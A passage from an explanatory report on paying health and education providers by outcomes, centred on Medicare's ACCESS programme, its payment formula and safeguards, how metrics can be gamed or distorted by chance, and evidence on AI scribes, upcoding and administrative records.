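A buyer can also write a proxy into a contract, so that a company earns more when the measure improves. The United States began testing this on a large scale in July 2026 with ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). ACCESS is a ten-year programme within Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Companies that join receive a fixed yearly payment for managing a patient's long-term condition, but they get the full amount only if enough of their patients reach targets for measures such as blood pressure, weight, pain or depression.

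The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, designed the programme for care that relies heavily on technology, though it does not require companies to use AI. Its examples include AI-guided exercise and coaching through an app. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) lists online clinics, makers of wearable devices and app developers among the participants.

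### The case against paying for activity

Medicare has traditionally paid for each service. For remote monitoring, it long required a device to send readings on at least 16 days in every 30, but did not require the patient's health to improve. In 2024 the health department's inspector general reported that about 43 per cent of Medicare patients with remote monitoring had missed at least one of its three parts: setting up the device, supplying it, and using the readings to manage treatment.

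AI makes paying for each service more expensive, because software can send another message or hold another check-in at almost no cost, and each one could be billed. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, expects AI to save money eventually but warns that it will first "turbocharge" medical billing (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

If an app lowers blood pressure with half as many appointments, a company paid by the appointment loses half its income, while a company paid by the result keeps the saving. The company paid by the result also shares the loss if its app doesn't work. Paying by result means CMS doesn't have to decide in advance which services are worth buying, which is useful when the software changes every few months.

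The main argument against paying by outcome is that outcomes depend on much besides the company's work, whereas payment per appointment is at least for something the company did. Patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the service, other doctors change their medicines, and readings vary from day to day.

### How ACCESS divides the payment

The programme began with four groups of conditions, which CMS calls tracks. The early cardio-kidney-metabolic track takes patients who have high blood pressure or at least two of these three conditions: prediabetes, abnormal blood fats, and obesity or excess weight around the waist. Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, a company can receive up to $360 for a patient's first year in this track and $180 for each later year.

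Medicare pays 80 per cent of the $360, or $288. The patient owes the other $72, which the company may waive if it does so for everyone. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the remaining $144 until the year is over. A company earns the full $144 only if at least 50 per cent of its patients meet every target that applies to them.

Below 50 per cent, the payment falls in proportion, but never to less than half. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out the formula, which gives these amounts:

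| Patients who meet every target | Medicare's payment per patient | Part paid after the year ends |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or fewer | $144 | $0 |
| 40% | $230 | $86 |
| 50% or more | $288 | $144 |

A separate reduction applies if too many patients start similar care elsewhere at Medicare's expense. CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions.

Under the formula, a company with 1,000 patients earns another $144,000 by moving from 250 successes to 500. Each extra success in that range brings in $576, twice what Medicare pays the company for a patient's whole year. Below 250 or above 500, an extra success earns nothing, although CMS may expel companies that perform very badly.

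### What counts as success

| Measure | Target at the end of the year | Patients it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130 mm Hg, or down by 15 | All |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or 5% weight loss | All |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar) | Below 6.5% | Those with prediabetes |
| LDL cholesterol | Below 100 mg/dL, or down by 30 | Those with abnormal blood fats |

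Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Earlier CMS texts, including the request for applications and the *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, give a fall of 10 mm Hg as the example, but the payment rules in force until the end of 2027 require a fall of 15 mm Hg.

A real fall of that size would be valuable. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 trials of blood pressure treatment and found that each reduction of 10 mm Hg cut major heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. But some targets are easier to meet than others. An HbA1c of 6.5 per cent is the usual threshold for diabetes, so a patient with prediabetes meets that target by not developing the disease. Someone who starts with a systolic pressure of 131 needs to lower it by only two points.

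### The safeguards

CMS has anticipated many of the ways in which a company could distort these measures:

- **Device and data rules.** Blood pressure readings must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them with a time stamp. Nobody may type in a value, and each submission must reflect an average of at least three readings. Blood tests must come from approved laboratories, devices or data networks.
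- **Quarterly reports.** Companies report blood pressure and weight about every three months. CMS uses these figures to monitor and audit companies, but not to calculate payment.
- **Dropouts.** Patients who leave or stop responding stay in the denominator, so a company can't improve its success rate by losing them. A missing final result also counts as a failure.
- **Public results.** A public directory will show each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were.
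- **Payment validation.** CMS can demand device logs, audit companies and recover money if they can't substantiate a value. It also looks for signs of overtreatment, which could otherwise be an easy way to reach a blood pressure target.
- **A randomised control group.** In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a group that cannot join that track for 12 months.

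The device rules have become stricter in one respect. In April, CMS changed its draft technical rules for sending data, replacing a single average blood pressure with the individual readings (CMS, *Change Log*, 2026). CMS can now see how much the readings varied and calculate the average itself.

Some gaps remain. Patients may report their own weight from a home scale. A transmitted blood pressure reading doesn't show whose it was or how many other readings the company left out. The calculation also excludes patients who become ineligible during the year. People with severe heart failure or advanced kidney disease can't enrol, so if CMS applies the same list later, some patients who get much worse will not count as failures.

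### One good reading out of ten

The timing rules leave room for luck and choosing among results. For this track, a company may submit final measures any time from day 275 to day 425 after the patient enrols, and a blood pressure value may be up to 15 days old.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a man's true average systolic pressure is 140 when he joins and still 140 a year later. His baseline value was also 140, so the easier of his two targets is a value below 130. Submitted values vary around his true average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that a single value falls below 130 is

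Φ((130 − 140) ÷ 8) = Φ(−1.25) ≈ 0.106,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. He therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of counting as a success although nothing has improved.

Now suppose the company obtains a fresh set of readings every 15 days. The 150-day window has room for ten sets. If each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one falls below 130 is

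1 − (1 − 0.106)¹⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The result depends heavily on how much the values vary:

| Standard deviation of submitted values | One set | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm Hg | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 6 mm Hg | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 8 mm Hg | 11% | 28% | 67% |

The 67 per cent is close to a worst case. A patient's readings in neighbouring fortnights tend to resemble each other, so ten sets are less useful than ten independent ones would be. The variation would also be smaller if each value averaged a week of readings instead of three taken at one sitting.

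The payment rules do not say whether a company may send a second final result after the first one fails. But it may not need to, because it sees the cuff's readings before sending any to CMS and can wait for a set that passes. The rules limit how old the chosen set can be but do not require it to be the latest or typical of the others. CMS does require companies to follow clinical guidelines on measurement and could compare the chosen set with the device's log, so a company that picked favourable readings would risk having to repay the money.

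A company could get the same result without meaning to game the metric. Good care includes measuring again when a patient's blood pressure is high. If the software prompts for a new reading every fortnight until the patient reaches the target, and then stops, it will automatically collect readings that are low by chance.

Patients must also meet their other targets. For a man of healthy weight with normal blood fats and no prediabetes, this means little more than not gaining weight. An obese man normally also has to lose 5 per cent of his weight. If he has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, independent of his blood pressure, his chance of meeting both targets is 20 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for blood pressure alone.

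The companies that help patients least would gain most from choosing which readings to report. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 patients are reliably on target, and the other 800 are like the man with a true average of 140 and have no other difficult target. If the company takes one set of readings from each patient, about 28 per cent succeed and Medicare pays about $164 per patient. If it reports the best of ten sets, 74 per cent succeed and it earns the full $288. A company that already had 60 per cent of its patients on target would gain nothing.

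### A high first reading

Blood pressure also tends to be lower at the second measurement when the first was unusually high. Some people with a high first reading have chronically high pressure, but others were just having a bad day. People measured on a bad day usually have lower readings the next time, so the group's average falls even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

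CMS's own example is a patient who starts at 160 and therefore has to reach 145. To see how often this could happen by chance, suppose that true averages across all patients have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 12, and that submitted values again vary around each patient's true average with a standard deviation of 8. Patients who first measure 160 then have an average true pressure of

140 + [12² ÷ (12² + 8²)] × (160 − 140) ≈ 154.

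With no treatment, they would appear to improve by six points, and about 20 per cent would reach 145 on a single later submission. About 36 per cent would have met the 10-point target in CMS's earlier texts, so the stricter rule removes a little under half of the undeserved successes.

The payment rules make high first measurements more likely. For patients who sign up without a referral, a company gets the $360 rate only if at least one measure is off target at the start. A patient whose true average is 128 but who measures 133 that day brings in twice as much as one who measures 128, and will probably pass at the end of the year.

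A company could also choose which baseline to submit. It has 60 days to do so, enough time to take four sets of readings two weeks apart. With a standard deviation of 8, the highest of four sets averages about 8 points above the patient's true pressure, and the lowest of ten averages about 12 points below it. The patient would appear to have improved by about 20 points even if their true pressure had not changed.

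Another rule lets companies benefit from a lucky reading late in the year. The request for applications required final results even for patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure that improvements lasted. Under the later payment rules, a company that reports success from day 275 onwards must keep sending data, but CMS uses any worse values only for monitoring, auditing and evaluation, and they don't cancel the success. The man with a true average of 140 could have a reading of 128 on day 275 and 141 on day 365, and still count as controlled.

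The rule protects against unlucky high readings but not lucky low ones. It is reasonable not to let one bad reading undo a year of good care, but requiring the average of three independent sets would treat both kinds of luck alike. In the example, this would cut the man's chance of passing from 11 to about 1.5 per cent.

### Why payment does not use the control group

The control group should show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Since CMS assigns people at random after they have tried to join, both groups contain people motivated enough to apply, and both should regress to the mean by similar amounts. CMS uses the control group to judge ACCESS as a whole, but it pays each company according to how its own patients' results compare with their starting values or with a fixed target.

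CMS says it sets targets relative to each patient's starting point because requiring everyone to get below 130 would give companies an incentive to avoid people who start at 170. Comparing patients with controls could also avoid that problem, but it would be hard to do for each company separately.

Suppose 500 people apply to one company, and 450 join while 50 become controls. If half of each group reached their targets, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them would be about 15 percentage points, wide enough for an excellent company to lose its payment by chance or a useless one to earn it. With 160 companies of that size, the combined control group would have 8,000 people and the margin would shrink to about one point. That is precise enough to judge the programme as a whole, but not to rank the companies in it.

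The controls would also need comparable blood pressure readings. Companies send cuffs to their own patients, while CMS plans to evaluate the programme using insurance claims, surveys and other data. If CMS measured blood pressure in a sample of controls, it could use the result to correct the threshold for everyone. If 30 per cent of controls met the targets with ordinary care, a company with a 50 per cent success rate would deserve credit for only about 20 percentage points.

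### Expansion before the first results

ACCESS has grown quickly. PALTmed (2026) reported in April that CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never treated Medicare patients. Payerchin reports 160 by September, and adds that private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to pay in similar ways. Medicare patients were receiving letters about the programme in November, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

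On 15 September, ten weeks after the launch, CMS announced tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that these will start in spring 2027 and that CMS will also extend the payment period for chronic bone and joint pain. In a plan published in November, CMS proposed outcome-based payment for AI used in managing chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*. The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care.

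None of these decisions could use results from ACCESS. Someone who enrolled on the first day, 5 July 2026, cannot have a final blood pressure result before 6 April 2027, and the company has until 3 September 2027 to submit it. Pain and depression results can arrive from January 2027. The early figures will also be skewed towards success, because companies have a reason to immediately report patients who have reached their targets and delay reporting the rest.

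### What happened when Britain paid family doctors by target

Older schemes give some idea of what to expect. In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to about a quarter of a family practice's income to its results on a long list of measures. For each clinical measure, payment rose with the practice's success rate until it reached an upper threshold:

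success rate = patients who met the target ÷ (patients diagnosed − patients excluded).

Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, such as those who were dying or could not tolerate the drugs. This protected patients from harmful treatment, but it also gave doctors some control over which patients counted towards their results.

The title of Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract: Treating, Cheating and Case Finding?*, lists three ways to raise the rate. Suppose 63 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure meet the target, and the upper threshold is 70 per cent. Treating means getting seven more patients under control. Cheating means excluding ten patients who missed the target but should have been counted, which makes the rate 63 ÷ 90, or 70 per cent. Case finding means looking for undiagnosed patients. If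 the doctors find 40 mild cases and 36 meet the target, the rate becomes 99 ÷ 140, or 71 per cent.

Case finding can make a rising rate hard to interpret. The newly diagnosed patients may well benefit, but the original 100 are no healthier than before.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma studied Scottish practices in the scheme's first two years. Practices that missed the upper threshold in the first year tended to exclude more patients in the second year than practices that had passed it, which suggests that some were gaming the measure. Such gaming does not seem to have been widespread. Doran and colleagues (2006) found that the typical English practice excluded about 6 per cent of its patients in the first year.

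The evidence on health is less encouraging. Serumaga and colleagues (2011) followed about 470,000 British patients with high blood pressure and found no detectable effect of the scheme on blood pressure control, heart attacks, strokes or deaths. Care was already improving before the payments began in 2004, so simply comparing results before and after would have overstated their effect. Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared British death rates with those of similar countries and found no significant reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme covered.

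ACCESS closes one of the British loopholes, since companies cannot exclude patients at their own discretion. But it is more lenient about blood pressure, because the British measure used the latest reading, and a patient whose pressure rose again before the end of the year stopped counting as a success. Both schemes reward finding mild cases. The British results are a reason to wait for the comparison with the control group before crediting ACCESS with any improvement. They do not show that ACCESS will fail, because it ties much more of a company's payment to outcomes and pays for services that many patients did not have before.

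### German health apps

German doctors can prescribe certain health apps, and public insurers pay for them. To join the official list permanently, an app must be shown to improve patients' health or their care, usually in a randomised trial. An app with promising early data can join the list for a trial period while its maker collects this evidence. The maker sets the price for the first year and then negotiates it with the insurers.

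A 2024 law requires that, from 2026, at least 20 per cent of an app's negotiated price depend on its results in everyday use. The law lists what to measure, including how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health.

If an app costs €200 for three months, at least €40 of that would depend on such results. Tying the €40 to use could lose the maker money when patients recovered early and stopped using the app. Patients' own ratings of their health would be closer to the outcome, but they also regress to the mean, because people tend to seek an app when they feel worst and would often improve without it.

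Germany and the United States use comparison groups at different stages. Germany generally requires a trial before it lists an app permanently, then adjusts part of the price using data without a control group. ACCESS admits companies without requiring a trial of their service, pays them by results from the start, and uses its control group to assess later whether the programme works. The German approach protects better against paying for an app that does nothing, while the American one lets new products reach patients sooner. No published study appears to have tested whether performance-based prices make German apps more effective.

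### Outcome-based contracts in schools

American schools tried paying companies by results long before they had AI. After the Texarkana contractors taught pupils the answers to test items, the federal government ran a larger and more careful experiment in the 1970–71 school year. It paid six companies according to pupils' test gains to teach reading and maths in 18 districts, often using teaching machines. Pupils in the companies' programmes did no better overall than similar pupils in ordinary classes, and the government ended the experiment.

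The idea has since returned, first for tutoring and more recently for software. The Southern Education Foundation, a non-profit in Atlanta, runs a centre that helps school districts write such contracts. Under its model, at least 40 per cent of the price depends on agreed results for pupils. The district also has duties, such as giving pupils time to use the service.

These contracts give the company a reason to get pupils to use what the district has bought, which would help with the five-percent problem. But a contract that counts only pupils who attended a minimum number of sessions has the same bias as a dosage claim. A fairer contract would count every pupil the district assigned to the service, as ACCESS counts patients who drop out.

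Regression to the mean is a bigger problem here than in blood pressure care because educational software has small effects. Suppose a district chooses pupils whose autumn scores average one standard deviation (SD) below the mean, on a test with a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 10 per cent of the variation in scores is noise. If nothing about the pupils changes relative to their classmates, their spring scores will average 0.9 SD below the mean. This apparent gain of 0.1 SD is larger than the 0.06 SD per year that Oreopoulos and Low found for Khan Academy with Khanmigo. A contract can largely avoid this problem by comparing each pupil's growth with that of pupils who had the same starting score.

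No published trial appears to have compared school districts that pay for software by results with districts that pay a flat fee. Such a trial would be simple to design. Districts buying the same product could be randomly assigned to pay by results or pay a flat fee, and all their pupils could take an independent test that did not affect the payment.

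## Administrative records as evidence

The companies in ACCESS collect many of the figures used to set their pay. Administrative data, the records that services keep in order to run, usually come from other organisations. Schools log attendance and grades, hospitals bill insurers, employers report wages and registrars record deaths, whether or not anyone is studying an AI tool. These records cover nearly everyone who uses a service, including people who would never answer a survey. They also span decades, so researchers can add a year of follow-up at very little cost.

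The weakness of administrative records is that many of the people who write them benefit from what they record. A hospital earns more when it records a sicker patient, and a school looks better when it records a pass.

| Record | Who writes it | What depends on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Death register | A doctor or coroner, then a registrar | Almost nothing for a school, clinic or AI company |
| Earnings in tax records | Employers | Tax, but nothing for the worker's old school |
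| Emergency hospital admission | The hospital | Payment for the stay |
| Diagnosis code | A clinician, a coder or software | The size of the payment |
| Course grade or credit | The teacher or school | The pupil's graduation and the school's reputation |

Even death registers are less reliable on the cause of death than on the fact of it, because the cause is a doctor's judgement. The most trustworthy records also tend to be the slowest and least sensitive. Deaths, for example, are too rare for most trials to detect a modest difference in mortality. Researchers therefore often use diagnosis codes and grades, which are plentiful and arrive within weeks.

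### When AI writes the notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the doctor to check. Separate coding tools read the notes and laboratory results and suggest diagnoses to list on the bill. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for note-taking or coding rose from 21 to 28 per cent in two years.

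American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and a fuller note can justify a higher one. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, measured how AI scribes affected billing at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They followed 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom chose to use a scribe, from January 2023 to April 2025, and compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among the other doctors over the same weeks. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. Insurers rejected no more of their claims than before.

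Most of that increase probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. The study's totals imply roughly ten visits per doctor per week, so heavier billing per visit would add about 0.4 units, less than a quarter of the 1.81-unit increase. The doctors were volunteers, and those who expected to get busier may have been more eager to try a scribe.

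A larger study covered more than 1,800 adopters of AI scribes at five academic health systems, including UCSF. HIT Consultant reports 0.49 extra visits a week. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports $167 a month in added revenue for each clinician from seeing more patients.

Figures from the companies that sell scribes are much higher. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), the report of a workshop for insurers, hospitals and technology firms, cites a gain of $1,004 a month at one hospital group. The figure comes from a report on customers of the vendor Suki. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the insurers' side, cites another vendor's claim.

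| Where the figure comes from | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Five academic systems (extra visits only) | About $2,000 |
| UCSF | $3,044 |
| Report on Suki's customers | About $12,000 |
| Another vendor's marketing | $13,000 |

The settings differ, but the vendors' figures may be too high for hospitals to budget on, and insurers worried by them may be overestimating the problem.

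AI scribes may change the list of diagnoses more than the bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. At Riverside Health in Virginia, according to the scribe's vendor, the number of diagnoses per visit that affect insurers' payments rose by 14 per cent. A researcher who used these records to compare health before and after the scribe was introduced would conclude that patients had become sicker.

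Simple comparisons over time can also make AI appear responsible for changes it did not cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for returning patients. But most hospitals adopted scribes late in that period, the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, and the study had no comparison group. Trilliant's earlier research had found similar increases across American clinics generally.

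### Fuller notes or upcoding

Coding intensity is the amount of illness or complexity that the codes on a bill describe. It can rise because records now include details doctors used to leave out, or because of upcoding, which means recording more illness or more complex care than the patient had. Hospitals and insurers disagree about which of these AI is causing.

Wennberg and colleagues provide the insurers' most detailed evidence, using claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans. American insurers commonly pay a hospital a set amount for each type of stay, and more if the patient has complications. Between spring 2022 and early 2025, the share of stays coded as complicated rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent at the 10 per cent of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent at the rest. Some gap in growth was inevitable because the researchers grouped the hospitals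 by growth.

They then compared diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which can raise the payment, with blood transfusions, which are harder to record if none was given.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
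| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so part of their rise could be a correction of earlier omissions. That explanation is weaker after they passed the other hospitals, and they ended about 50 per cent higher. The transfusion figures are less decisive than they look, because most women with this diagnosis had no transfusion even in 2022. Doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron instead.

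Wennberg and colleagues also describe an audit at a hospital group where the diagnosis had jumped from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the dispute, but an insurer ran the audit and chose one of the most extreme hospital groups in the country. No one measured whether the hospitals used AI, and the researchers inferred its role from the timing and from vendors' announcements.

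In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its plans' costs between 2023 and 2025. BCBSA's earlier projection for the whole country was about $2.3 billion. Razia Hashmi of BCBSA said some of the change might be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Vendors reply that their tools correct years of incomplete notes (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

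The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the hospitals' case that the population is ageing, simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and coding rules have changed. As evidence that patients are sicker, it reports that the case-mix index rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the disputed diagnosis codes, so upcoding would raise it too. Independent evidence would have to come from something like laboratory results, or deaths among patients of the same age.

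The health economist Christopher Whaley says in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) that many of the newly recorded conditions are real, but some raise the bill without affecting the patient's treatment. PHTI also warns that accurate coding can increase spending, because insurers set their prices when notes were less complete.

An auditor could often determine whether a note is accurate by comparing it with the recording of the appointment, as Dai and colleagues recommend. But GAO notes that some tools do not keep recordings, and that few independent studies have checked these tools' accuracy. Both sides at PHTI's workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, but Axios reported in April 2026 that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have begun a nationwide study.

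Some insurers have responded to heavier coding with automatic payment cuts. Since October 2025, Cigna has paid for many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the claim. A clinic that never bought a scribe may lose money under such a policy without having gained from the heavier coding. The cuts can also distort research, because payment data would make visits appear to be getting simpler when only the payment rule had changed.

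### Risk scores in private Medicare plans

Insurers have a similar incentive in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that more than half of Medicare patients choose. Medicare pays each plan a yearly amount per member, multiplied by a risk score that depends on the member's age, sex and diagnoses in the previous year. The score is meant to stop plans from avoiding sick people.

Suppose the base payment is $12,000 (the numbers in this example are invented but realistic). A woman's age gives her 0.40 points and her diabetes adds 0.17, so the plan receives 0.57 × $12,000 = $6,840. If someone also records heart failure, worth 0.36 points, the plan receives 0.93 × $12,000 = $11,160. The plan receives the extra $4,320 whether or not she is treated for heart failure. The diagnosis has to appear again every year, so the plan loses money if a doctor forgets to mention a lifelong condition.

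Plans therefore search members' records for diagnoses that doctors did not submit. These chart reviews once needed large teams of coders, but software can now scan millions of pages. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, note that some coding vendors receive a share of the revenue they add, which gives them a reason to record more severe illness than the evidence justifies.

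In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that diagnoses found only in chart reviews had brought plans an estimated $6.7 billion for 2017. More than 99 per cent of the reviews added diagnoses rather than deleting them. The report did not distinguish reviews done by software from those done by hand.

A one-sided review can inflate payments even if every diagnosis it adds is correct. Suppose a plan's records omit 50 real diagnoses and contain 50 false ones of equal value, so the errors cancel out. A review that adds the missing 50 and ignores the false ones leaves the plan overpaid for 50 diagnoses. An auditor who checked only the additions would find no errors.

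Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding, Trilliant Health notes. The government had accused it of searching patients' histories for unclaimed diagnoses and pressing doctors to add them, sometimes months after the appointment. Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million to settle similar claims. Settlements do not establish that the allegations were true, and the government has struggled to prove such allegations in court. In 2025 a court-appointed official recommended ruling for UnitedHealth in a large case about chart reviews because the government had not shown that the diagnoses were false.

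Medicare cuts all plans' risk scores by 5.9 per cent to allow for heavier coding. AHA cites an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission, reported in 2025, that upcoding still contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The uniform cut also penalises plans that code cautiously, which gives them a reason to search for more diagnoses to record.

### The readmissions programme

Recording extra diagnoses can make patients look sicker and their care look better. In October 2012, Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients returned within 30 days more often than expected after treatment for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Readmission rates for these conditions fell, and early studies attributed the decline to the penalties.

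The expected rate depends on how ill the patients were, which analysts judge from diagnosis codes. In January 2011, after Congress had approved the programme but before the penalties began, a new electronic billing standard let hospitals list about 25 diagnoses instead of about ten, so patients suddenly appeared to have more illnesses.

To see the effect, suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return in each of two years. In the first year, their recorded diagnoses imply that 200 should return, so the adjusted rate is 20 per cent. In the second year, longer lists of diagnoses raise the expected number to 220. The adjusted rate becomes

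(200 ÷ 220) × 20 = 18.2 per cent,

although exactly as many patients came back.

Ody and colleagues (2019) found that adjusting for the new billing standard removed 48 per cent of the apparent decline in readmissions for the targeted conditions. They then adjusted for these conditions' higher initial readmission rates, which had further to fall than those of the comparison groups. After both corrections, the decline was statistically indistinguishable from the decline among patients and hospitals that the penalties did not cover. The programme may have had no effect, or it may have reduced readmissions everywhere. The billing change was enough to make the early studies wrong, even without any gaming.

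An AI scribe that adds a diagnosis to each visit could have the same effect on any result that analysts adjust for illness, including the public results of companies in ACCESS.

Death records provided a separate check on the programme, but did not settle whether it harmed patients. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, which might mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed to be readmitted. Khera and colleagues (2018) found no increase beyond the existing trend. Both teams counted deaths, but they disagreed about what would have happened without the programme.

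### Higher grades for the same exam answers

The share of American college students who complete a degree fell in the 1970s and 1980s and has risen since the 1990s. Denning and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using national surveys and the records of nine large public universities. Better-prepared students and better-funded colleges explained little or none of the rise. Grades explained most of it, since students with higher grades are more likely to graduate and average grades had gone up.

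At one public liberal arts college that had given identical exams in different years, the researchers found that students with the same exam performance received higher grades in later years. Grading there had become more lenient, so more learning alone cannot explain the higher grades. Evidence from one college cannot prove that the same happened everywhere, but the national pattern is consistent with more lenient grading.

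Lenient marking need not be gaming. A lecturer may mark generously out of kindness or to avoid complaints, and a degree can help a graduate find work even if the standard has slipped. But a college that introduced an AI tutor during those years and compared graduation rates before and after would have credited the tutor with the effect of lenient marking. Chatbots also make grades harder to interpret, because a grade for coursework done at home now partly reflects what the student's software can do.

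### Following users for years

Record linkage can combine a product's detailed data with the broad coverage of public records. The company or school supplies a list of who had access to the tool, an agency matches it to registers of exams, earnings, hospital stays or deaths, and researchers receive the combined file without names.

Older trials show how much administrative records can add. A Scottish trial gave 6,595 middle-aged men with high cholesterol either a statin or a placebo for about five years. Researchers then followed them through hospital and death records, and after 20 years the death rate was 13 per cent lower among the men given the statin. A Tennessee trial in the 1980s randomly assigned young children to small or ordinary classes. Chetty and colleagues (2011) matched 95 per cent of the children to tax records and found that those from small classes were more likely to be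 in college at 20, though their earnings at 27 were not detectably higher.

Researchers need permission to link records. Some laws let them do this without asking each person, but a company that plans to link records should normally ask people when they sign up. Those who agree may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse. If researchers ask before assigning anyone to a group in a trial, refusals make the participants less typical but do not make the two groups differ from each other.

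Errors in matching people to death records can make an ineffective tool appear beneficial, because anyone the agency fails to find in the death register is counted as alive. Suppose a health app has 10,000 users and 10,000 controls, and 500 people die in each group. The agency finds 95 per cent of the deaths among controls, whose clinics supplied full names and dates of birth, but only 85 per cent among users, who signed up with nicknames. The records then show 475 deaths among controls and 425 among users, so the app appears to cut deaths by about 11 per cent. Collecting the same identifiers from everyone before assigning the groups would largely prevent this.

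Administrative records leave some people out. A state's school records lose pupils who move away or switch to private schools, wage records often omit the self-employed, and insurance claims omit people without insurance. If an AI tutor helped pupils win places at universities in other states, the state's data could omit its most successful users.

Studies with long follow-up still need a control group. Pupils who choose an AI tutor at 12 may differ from their classmates in ways that also affect their earnings at 30, and even accurate tax records would not separate those differences from the tutor's effect. A school district with too few licences for everyone could allocate them by lottery and keep the list, so that researchers could compare the earnings of pupils who did and did not get one. If the district later gave the tutor to all its pupils, the comparison would show the effect of getting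 it earlier.

A control group also protects against gradual changes in the records, such as increasingly lenient grading, if they affect both groups equally. It does not help when the tool itself writes the record. In a randomised trial of an AI scribe, patients in the scribe group could appear to have more illnesses only because their notes were fuller. The researchers would need an outcome that the scribe does not record, such as deaths or blood tests done on the same schedule in both groups.

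## Assessments and study designs that resist manipulation

Researchers have to use a test or questionnaire to find out whether a child understands fractions or a patient feels less depressed, because no public register records these outcomes. Companies often describe the assessment they use as "validated", but this means little unless they say for what purpose, because the evidence behind an assessment supports some uses of its scores and not others.

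### What "validated" means

A reliable assessment gives similar scores when the same person takes it twice and nothing has changed. An assessment also needs to cover its subject, so a fractions test should include comparing and dividing as well as adding. Coverage is easier to judge where people agree on what the subject contains. Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) points out that American states have set out what pupils should know in maths each year, while nobody has settled what "student engagement" consists of.

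Test developers also compare a test's scores with other measures. Scores on a new maths test should correlate strongly with scores on established maths tests and less strongly with scores on reading tests. A score should also mean the same thing in different groups. If a word problem about baseball confuses children who have never seen the game, they will score lower than classmates who are equally good at maths.

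Developers usually collect evidence of an assessment's validity from people who have little reason to push the score up or down. An assessment can pass every check under those conditions and become misleading once money or prizes depend on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore includes consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test.

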